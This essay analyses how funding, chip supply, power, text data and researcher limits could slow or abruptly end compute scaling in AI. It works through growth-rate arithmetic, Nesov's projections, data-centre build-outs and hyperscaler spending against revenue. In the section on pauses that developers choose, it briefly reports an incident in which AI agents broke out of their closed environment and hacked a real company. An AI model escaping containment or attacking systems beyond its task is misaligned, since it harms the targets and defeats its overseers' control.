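# How funding and talent limits could end scaling-driven AI progress abruptly

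## What scaling consumes and what an abrupt end would mean

Scaling in artificial intelligence means building more capable systems mainly by using more computing power, money, electricity, data and research staff. These inputs have grown several-fold a year, which can't continue forever. Growth could stop within a year or two if funders can no longer pay for it or no longer want to, or it could slow over many years as each doubling becomes harder to arrange. The difference matters for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people.

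*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues for a gradual slowdown. It expects shortages of chips, power and researchers to start limiting progress between about 2028 and 2032, but says progress "won't suddenly halt". (It uses a stricter definition of AGI, a system better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks.) The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for an abrupt end. It says companies may "sharply reduce" their spending on scaling if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars fail to bring in revenue. The two positions are closer than these quotations suggest, since 80,000 Hours also lists an economic crisis among the events that could delay larger training runs by several years.

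### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the basic rule of scaling in *Three Observations* (2025): a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. As a formula,

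capability ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past results. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds b to capability. So does going from 10 to 100, and from 100 to 1,000, although that last step takes 900 more units and the first took only 9. An order of magnitude is one such factor of ten.

Equal yearly gains therefore require compute to multiply by the same factor every year. If compute grows by a factor of g in a year, that year's gain is b × log₁₀(g), so fivefold growth gives 0.70b and 2.5-fold growth gives 0.40b. A developer that uses the same compute as last year, however large the amount, gets no further improvement from scaling.

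Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training compute has tended to bring a predictable improvement, across six orders of magnitude of model size. They add that this pattern may not hold beyond the range of past data, and that it concerns technical measures of performance, which do not necessarily reflect what customers will pay for. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

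The constants in the logarithmic rule also change. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Linear gains from exponential growth in compute fit the logarithmic rule, but more than doubling the rate of those gains took a new training method as well as more compute.

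### The inputs and how fast they grow

Epoch AI's latest estimate, updated on 5 November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and it has multiplied the compute behind leading models by about 10,000. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Because the growth rate is an average over nearly six years, it is weak evidence about the pace of the past twelve months. 80,000 Hours reports that growth has slowed somewhat in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while developers have moved compute into teaching models to reason.

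| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | 0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 | Epoch AI |
| Compute per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49× | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Duration of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 0.15 | Epoch AI |
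| Size of training datasets | 2.5× | 0.40 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2–6× | 0.30–0.78 | Bengio and colleagues |

Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The growth in training cost (3.5) multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar (1.49) is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. The match is rough because Epoch AI measures chip prices from 2023 and training compute from 2020. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

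The money buys chips, which need buildings and power. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023. The largest sites now approach a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Developers have also stretched their budgets by training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, regardless of conditions in the credit markets.

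Data has constrained scaling less than many people feared. The public internet holds roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are already near that size. But in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, models can now produce a good deal of their own training material.

Even with enough money, AI companies take longer to add researchers than any other input. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, according to an 80,000 Hours article. The article argues that each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of improvement needs an exponentially growing research workforce. OpenAI's headcount is a crude measure of growth in its research workforce, since many of its employees sell or maintain products.

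### Measuring the distance still to go

Four terms recur in arguments about how much scaling remains.

Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. At growth of 1.49 times a year, $100 million buys this year what would have cost $149 million a year ago. The gains come in jumps. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

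Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that needs 9 units of compute now will need 3 next year and 1 the year after. Bengio and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain as the middle estimate, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Their example is GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

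Effective compute is compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some reference date. 80,000 Hours multiplies fourfold annual growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency to get 12-fold annual growth in effective compute. Using Epoch AI's more recent figure of fivefold growth in compute would make it 15-fold.

The remaining gap is the effective compute still missing between today's systems and AGI. An early example of this framing is *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote between two invented characters. The sceptic guesses that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2×10²⁵ on 80,000 Hours' figures, which leaves a gap of 9.7 orders of magnitude. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute would close that gap in a little over eight years. Patel called such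 curves "handwavy", and his target was a system that could speed up AI research, which may fall short of AGI. The framing is useful because more spending, cheaper chips and better methods can all fill the same gap, so a forecaster can ask what happens when one of them stops.

### Three things that can change abruptly

"Abrupt" can describe a change in the inputs to scaling, in the capabilities developers build from them, or in a forecaster's estimate of when AGI will arrive. People who argue about a sudden end to AI progress often switch between these meanings, though any one can change suddenly while the others change gradually.

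Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed sharply, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Capabilities kept rising steadily on Epoch AI's index, perhaps partly because the leading developers were taking a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have added compute faster than the world as a whole and cannot do so indefinitely. Once their share is large, their growth will depend on total production. This episode is therefore weaker evidence about a later slowdown in chip sales, when the top developers would have less room to expand their share.

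Capabilities can jump while inputs grow at their usual rate. Language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A broader example is the growth in AI systems' time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it on software and research tasks. 80,000 Hours reports that it doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since. By then, developers had started to apply reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to reasoning, while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate.

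A forecast can fail even when nothing unusual happens to the other two. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours author predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 models had solved nearly all of them, and he had to move his estimate by years.

A funding crisis would probably affect the three at different times. Lenders can stop making new loans within a week, but builders who already have their money would keep opening data centres for a year or two, and developers would keep training better models in them. Some forecasters would update gradually, revising their dates in small steps as estimates of the remaining gap changed. Others would have included a cutoff in their forecasts from the start, after which the yearly chance of AGI is much lower.

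### Record spending can go with stalled growth

Here, a "funding stop" means that spending on AI compute stops growing or falls within about a year. It is one possible cause of a "compute slowdown", a lasting fall in the growth rate of compute. Limited chip production could also cause a slowdown, even if investors were still eager to fund more compute.

The definition includes spending that levels off because of the logarithmic rule. Suppose a company's yearly spending on chips has been doubling and is now $200 billion, with $400 billion due next year. If spending stays at $200 billion, it ends up 0.30 orders of magnitude below the trend. If it drops to $150 billion, the shortfall is 0.43, and even then most of the loss comes from the missing growth. Compute would still rise somewhat on a flat budget, because chips keep getting cheaper.

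Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, can reach a record even as its growth slows. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This was a record, up 22% on the previous quarter and 84% on the year. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives a similar total of $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. But the four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 fell slightly, to between $720 billion and $740 billion. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. That would be at or near another record, but quarterly growth would drop from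 22% to somewhere between slightly below zero and 7%.

Late deliveries seem to have caused the flat quarter, and a single flat quarter does not mean funding has stopped. Microsoft trimmed its capital spending figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

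Borrowing is a clearer example of growth that has nearly stopped without a decline. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, from late October 2026, quotes a Morgan Stanley strategist on bonds that data-centre owners repay out of rents and mortgages. Sales of these bonds had reached about $22 billion for the year, barely level with the year before. That is small compared with the hyperscalers' budgets. Bloomberg also reported that Citadel Securities had warned clients about AI debt, though the firm was not predicting an imminent credit crunch. Tighter borrowing has a greater effect on neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and have mostly bought them with borrowed money.

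### Pauses that developers choose

Developers or governments may also stop training on purpose, for safety reasons. 80,000 Hours expects rapid progress for at least two more years unless there is either a collective agreement to slow down or a major economic disruption.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 is an example of what might prompt a developer to halt training. Large teams of AI agents found unknown flaws in software, broke out of their closed environment and hacked a real company. A developer that halts training after an event like that still has its chips, staff and credit, and can start again once it trusts its safeguards. A funding stop reduces later supply, because chips that companies didn't order and data centres they didn't begin will be missing two years later, even if investors have regained confidence by then.

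A safety pause and a funding stop would look much alike on a chart of training compute for a few months, but they should change a forecast in different ways. A safety pause tends to follow from systems having become more capable than their makers can control, so it is no reason to think the remaining gap is wide. A funding stop is more likely to follow from disappointing revenue, which may be a sign that the systems are less useful than investors had hoped. A long enough pause could turn into a funding stop, because interest on the loans for the chips is due even if nobody is using the chips for training.

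## How fast compute would grow once spending levelled off

How much compute a flat budget still adds depends on price-performance. For any year's purchases,

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

If price-performance rises 1.4-fold in a year, a company that doubles its spending buys 2.8 times as much compute as the year before, and one that keeps its spending flat buys 1.4 times as much. A company that halves its spending buys only 0.7 times as much, but if it keeps the halved budget for another year, the same rise in price-performance brings its compute almost back to the original level.

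A company's installed compute keeps growing for a while after its purchases level off. Suppose chips last four years and a company has doubled its purchases every year, buying 1 unit of compute, then 2, 4 and 8. It now owns 15 units. If it keeps buying 8 a year, it will own 22 units after one year, 28 after two and 32 after three, where the total levels off. Its stock therefore more than doubles after spending stops growing, even if chips get no cheaper.

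### Nesov's projection

In the LessWrong forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) applied this arithmetic to training systems, the sets of chips developers use to train a single leading model. He extrapolated from three of these systems to 2028.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4: about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2×10¹⁸ | not given |
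| 2024 | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5: about 100,000 H100s | 1×10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas: 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the leading system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. The cost rises 2.35 times a year between 2024 and 2026. Nesov got price-performance from the full cost of a site, including buildings and networking. An H100 came to about $45,000, and a Blackwell chip with 2.5 times the speed to about $55,000, which is an improvement of 1.42 times a year. The long-run trend he took from Epoch AI was 1.39 after inflation, and he used 1.4 for the future. (Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, a little under 3.55, because the costs cover only the second half of the period, when speed grew more slowly.)

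At the same pace a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the second figure out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then, a condition that turns largely on revenue. Without that money, growth drops from 3.55 times a year to 1.4. The leading system would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the time needed to repeat that rise is

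log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

which runs to about 2050. Six years of scaling would be followed by more than two decades of the same scaling in slow motion.

Nesov's figure of 3.55 is lower than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds because it covers only the speed of the machine, not the length of the run. Developers have also been making runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and 3.55 × 1.4 is 5.0. The two estimates come from different data, so the exact match is partly luck. Once runs reach their maximum economic length around 2027, training compute would grow 1.4 times a year on flat budgets, instead of 5.

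### The path so far

Nesov's figure for 2026, which works out at 1.1 million H100s, has proved close. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated on 1 November 2026, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 1.02 million H100s. Only Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million, is larger. The Abilene estimate covers all eight buildings. Oracle, which owns the chips, had confirmed six of them by September, and Epoch AI inferred the opening date of the other two from satellite images. The site cost about $31 billion, more than Nesov expected.

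The growth rate also fits. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. The estimate is based on ten observations, and when Epoch AI randomly varied them within their likely errors, the factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

The plans for 2028 fall well short of Nesov's projection of a system equal to about 15 million H100s. The largest site in Epoch AI's data is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will reach 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. The site would cost about three-fifths as much as the system in Nesov's projection but have less than a third of its compute. Starting from Colossus 2 today, the compute of the largest system would grow a little over twofold a year.

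Part of the gap comes from prices. Epoch AI's estimates imply about $31,000 per H100-equivalent at Abilene, where Nesov had assumed $22,000, and about $19,000 at Fairwater in 2028. Between the two sites, the price falls by a factor of close to 1.4 a year, as he assumed. This is hardly independent support for his assumption, because the cost estimates for both sites come to about $38 billion per gigawatt. The improvement therefore seems to reflect only Epoch AI's expectation that newer chips will provide more compute per watt.

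Three things could still narrow the gap. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and since sites take about two years to build, one started now could open in late 2028. Developers could train one model across several campuses, which they have so far done only for models below the frontier. And companies can enlarge their plans, as Microsoft did this year when it replaced its design for the northern part of the Wisconsin site with one for nine buildings. But large projects tend to fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would be finished by late 2027.

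Epoch AI also expected in its June analysis that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth would return to trend once QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion open. On 30 October, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million after changing its estimate of which chips the site would use, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The largest single site may therefore barely grow for most of a year while the hyperscalers' capital spending is at a record. Someone tracking only the size of the largest site could mistake this pause for a funding stop.

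### The objection from chip supply

A commenter under Nesov's post estimated a milder slowdown by counting chips instead of dollars. The commenter treated training compute as the product of how much calculation a square millimetre of chip can do, how many square millimetres the factories make, what share of them goes into one system, and how long the training run lasts. The commenter put near-term growth in the first three at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's rate for the boom.

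They differ after that. The share of the world's chips in one system can't rise forever, so its growth factor drops to 1. If investment also slows, the commenter expected chip production to grow 1.3 times a year and efficiency 1.2 times, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold rise would take 17 years instead of 22 or 23.

The commenter suspected that the two numbers differed because Nesov had held profit margins fixed. Nvidia earns very high margins while buyers compete for its chips. When investment growth slows, those margins should shrink, and a flat budget would then buy more compute than we would expect from manufacturing costs alone.

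Nesov replied that buyers can gain from lower margins only once. He estimated that the avoidable margin is at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing all of it would let a dollar buy about 2.5 times as much compute, equivalent to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4 times a year, out of 22.5 years. If chip prices fell before 2029, the extra compute would come during the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper. Google has already avoided some of Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips.

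This seems right, though the commenter accepted that margins did not explain the whole difference. The rest comes from what each meant by a slowdown. Nesov had modelled perfectly flat spending, while the commenter had assumed that factories would keep expanding, which requires funding. Nesov later allowed for long-run growth in spending of about 1.1 times a year, and 1.1 × 1.4 is 1.54. That moved his date for repeating the 2,000-fold rise from 2050 to about 2045, and the two agreed on roughly 1.55 times a year. Nesov expected the growth to be uneven, with a slump in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

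Another reply was that compute might instead grow more slowly, because chipmakers pay for research on better chips out of sales. If sales level off, the research may too, and price-performance could then improve much more slowly than 1.4 times a year, perhaps hardly at all. Nesov answered that the historical trend had survived many changes in its causes, but granted that the slowdown he described would be worse if the trend ended. The objection is a reason not to treat the identity's two factors as independent, even though the identity is true by definition. This matters less in the first few years after a funding stop, because chip designs take years to develop and falling margins would push prices down.

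| Growth in compute per year | What it assumes | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55× | Nesov's trend for 2022–2026 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1.56× | Spending slows, chip factories keep expanding | 5.2 | 17 |
| 1.49× | Flat spending, Epoch AI's recent price-performance trend | 5.8 | 19 |
| 1.4× | Flat spending, Nesov's price-performance trend | 6.8 | 23 |
| 1.2× | Flat spending, and research on chips slows too | 12.6 | 42 |

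The last rate is only an illustration. Compute growing 1.4 times a year would take 20 years to grow as much as it would in about 15 years at 1.56 times a year. That difference is small compared with the drop from 3.55 times a year that everyone in the exchange expected. The drop would also return growth to roughly its rate before deep learning. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gives a doubling time of about 20 months for machine learning compute in that period, which is 1.5 times a year.

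### CSET's warning in 2022

Forecasts of a compute slowdown have a mixed record. In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser examined a trend that OpenAI had described in 2018. The compute used to train record-setting models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5 times a year. They concluded that a slowdown was close and "may have already begun".

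They gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors that engineers struggled to manage. They also calculated that if the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. They advised governments to put more effort into training and attracting researchers and less into outspending rivals on compute.

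CSET's literal claim, that training compute could not keep growing 11.5 times a year, was correct. Since 2020 compute has grown about 5 times a year, and over six years that difference compounds to a factor of about 150. Growth may have already slowed before CSET published, since other researchers in 2022 measured a doubling time of six months for the whole deep-learning period. But the warning would have led readers to expect that compute would stop being the main way to improve AI, and it didn't. Companies raised their budgets far above previous levels, bought the chips, and found ways to run 100,000 of them together. When CSET later announced a talk on its compute research, it still described growth in the largest models' needs as slowing.

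Nesov, like CSET, extends an exponential trend until the budget looks too large, so the argument deserves some of the same doubt. But the sums are now larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts spending on data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier share. In 2022 a budget could grow a hundredfold and still be small for a large technology company, whereas few if any companies could pay for a $770 billion system out of their own cash.

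### Limits that money cannot lift quickly

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for things to be made. In a newsletter essay from around mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how much longer the wait gets as a lab invests more in compute.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million–$1 billion | about 6 months |
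| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. It argues that investors won't commit a thousand times as much at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will instead increase their investment in steps, seeing what the new systems earn before deciding on the next. Longer waits delay those decisions and so slow growth. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and at its growth rate of 2.2 times a year, that would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035, which implies that the value of the stock would grow about 1.5 times a year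 on average.

So far builders have moved faster than this. The essay projected that Meta's Hyperion would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects completion in 2028. Companies also haven't waited for each step to pay off. Microsoft's first Wisconsin building opened in April 2026, and by mid-May crews were already levelling ground for the nine planned to follow. Epoch AI had acknowledged that the extra wait might be only about four months per tenfold increase. Overlapping the steps saves time, but companies then commit to the next site before they know what the last one earns.

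Chip factories are the slowest item in the table. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, made the equivalent of 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. All the AI chips bought worldwide through 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Nesov's system for 2028 alone would use three-quarters as much. Output could grow quickly because AI started with a small share of TSMC's most advanced production, which the commenter who counted chips put at 5–10%. That left plenty of capacity to take over from phones and other products. Once AI has taken all it can, more chips will require new factories. At the commenter's 1.65-fold yearly growth, AI would fill every advanced production line in about five to six years. Other customers won't give up all of their capacity, so the limit should come sooner, and another reply to Nesov expected it around 2028.

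Memory and packaging can run short before that. An AI processor needs fast memory mounted right beside it, and the same commenter thought in 2025 that the supply of memory and packaging was limiting how fast AI absorbed TSMC's spare capacity. Memory is made in specialised factories, so a shortage probably lasts about as long as it takes to equip or build one. Buyers would first notice higher prices, which lower price-performance, so a flat budget would buy less compute than the identity gives with a fixed 1.4.

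Power has kept up so far, at least at the largest sites. The record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, though some developers shorten the wait by installing gas turbines on site, as at Abilene. Rising costs are a more general problem. Tolomia (2026) reported in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* that land, labour, transformers and permits were all becoming more expensive at once, and that one project's price had risen to $16 billion. Chips provide more computing per dollar over time, but buildings and transformers don't get cheaper, so a site's price-performance can improve more slowly than its chips' does.

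### Text

Nesov also expected natural text to run short near the end of the decade. Training a model efficiently means increasing its size and its training text together, and the text required grows with the square root of compute. Most leading models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each word. The design saves compute but needs more text for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). For a model that uses one part in 32, Nesov estimated 240 tokens per active parameter. By the usual approximation that training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token,

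tokens needed ≈ √(240 × compute ÷ 6).

A training run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what Abilene could do, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion. Two large open models of 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, holds about 240 trillion before filtering for quality.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In the experiments Nesov relied on, repeating a dataset five times was almost as good as having five times as much data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. He concluded that the data needs of 2026 were manageable, but that training in 2028 would need about 100 trillion tokens used 14 times, which probably wouldn't work well. A commenter pointed out that those experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and that a collection forty times larger may already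 contain most ideas many times over, in which case repetition would stop helping earlier.

The limited supply of human-written text makes extra compute less useful for one kind of training, but developers can move compute to video, synthetic text or reinforcement learning. The effect would also come on slowly, because a tenfold increase in compute raises the need for text only about threefold.

### Which limits give notice

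Outsiders can see most of these limits coming. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build, and a large data centre shows up in satellite images and permit filings long before it opens. Compute would also grow faster under a shortage of factories than under a shortage of money. If one system's share of the world's chips stops rising but chip output and efficiency keep growing at the commenter's boom-time rates, compute still grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.35 × 1.65). The Wisconsin plan implies nearly the same rate. Compute growth would slow, but much less than under flat budgets, where it would fall to a factor of 1.4 a year.

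Delivery delays for chips, memory and equipment come with less warning, perhaps a few months. Microsoft's suppliers were late this autumn, which affected a single quarter's capital spending. Unless a shortage persists, the delayed compute still arrives and the growth rate recovers.

Decisions by governments and grid operators can take effect overnight. The clearest recent case is the pause on grid approvals in Texas in August 2026. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state, so a long pause there would matter nationally. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes other local obstacles to OpenAI's building programme, including a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and opposition to a site in Michigan. But a halt to approvals mostly affects projects that haven't yet secured their power, and those would have opened a year or more later. The shortage of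 compute would therefore appear well after the decision, and builders could meanwhile look for power in other states.

While money is plentiful, another company can take over a project that one company drops. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft is now listed as the owner and user of the chips there. If funding stopped, the other potential buyers would be cutting their budgets too.

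## How long revenue can pay for further scaling

A company can pay for compute with this year's income, savings, or money from lenders and shareholders, who expect to get it back from later income. Customers therefore eventually have to pay for all the compute. Spending on compute can keep growing only while revenue, or revenue that investors have good reason to expect, grows about as fast. Eager investors can postpone this limit for some years.

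The revenue needed depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose it lasts five years and its owners want a return of 12% a year. Each dollar they spend must then bring in about 28 cents a year, after running costs, for five years. If spending grows 77% a year, roughly the pace of 2026, most of the equipment is new, and owners need yearly revenue of only about a third of that year's spending. If spending then stays flat for five years, the revenue they need rises to 1.4 times yearly spending, four times as much as before. So a boom looks more affordable than it is, and owners who stop increasing their spending still need several years of revenue growth.

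### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

As of late April 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, about 77% more than in 2025. *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (劉, 2026) puts the top of each company's range at $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion each for Microsoft and Alphabet, and $145 billion for Meta. If their total spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so their spending would rise from about 2% of today's economy to about an eighth of it.

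The spending plans have changed since April. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Οι hyperscalers επιβεβαιώνουν το AI story* (2026) reported that Amazon and Alphabet raised theirs over the summer, partly because memory and AI chips had become more expensive. Some of the extra money therefore buys no extra compute. By November, planned spending for 2026 was about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

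Microsoft's figure is uncertain. 聯合新聞網 gives $170 billion, first for the fiscal year to June 2027 and then for calendar 2027, but calendar 2026 fits better. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September and expects to spend more than $50 billion from October to December. If $170 billion were the fiscal-year total, less than $75 billion would remain for the following six months, when its finance chief expects spending to speed up. With Microsoft at $170 billion, the four companies' total for 2026 is about $740 billion.

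Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, LaC News24 reported. Spending would then grow by about 57%, or less if the estimate includes companies beyond these four. Alphabet's finance chief said only that its spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). She promised details with the next results. 聯合新聞網 reported a figure of more than $300 billion for Alphabet, but that figure does not appear in her quoted remarks.

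Bank of America also expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left from their operations after capital spending, to be about −$163 billion in 2027. Their operations would therefore generate about $1 trillion in cash that year. The table assumes that this operating cash grows 20% a year afterwards, close to the past year's revenue growth at seven large technology companies.

| Year | $725 billion growing 77% a year | $740 billion growing 57% a year | Cash from operations |
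|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.74 trillion | not estimated |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | $1.83 trillion | $1.20 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | $2.87 trillion | $1.44 trillion |

The companies can cover the gap in 2027. Alphabet alone held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. In 2028 alone, the gap would be $0.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Growth near the present rate would then have to end unless AI adds several hundred billion dollars a year to cash flow or outside investors make up the difference.

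If the hyperscalers instead let spending rise only as fast as their cash, by 20% a year, the compute they buy would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.2 × 1.4, where 1.4 is Nesov's rate for price-performance), compared with about 2.5-fold if spending grows 77% a year. Reaching the limit of what they can afford would therefore slow the growth of compute, but wouldn't necessarily stop the funding.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). That left free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, down from +$24.6 billion a year earlier. A one-off payment of $5.2 billion for a European fine accounts for more than half of the deficit. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%, almost as fast as capital spending, which slightly more than doubled.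 But advertising revenue, still nearly two-thirds of Alphabet's total, grew only 11%.

Microsoft met the condition, as revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter while its capital spending grew 30%, though late deliveries held that spending down. Meta has no cloud business to rent out its data centres, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in August that Meta's new AI applications were not yet earning much revenue of their own.

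### What Anthropic earns and owes

Part of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from AI developers buying compute. When a developer is spending its investors' money, those purchases are weak evidence that final customers will pay for AI, so the developers' own revenue is better evidence.

Anthropic published its accounts this autumn before selling shares to the public. Its amended prospectus of 2 November reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, according to The Tech Portal. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter.

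| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 145% | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

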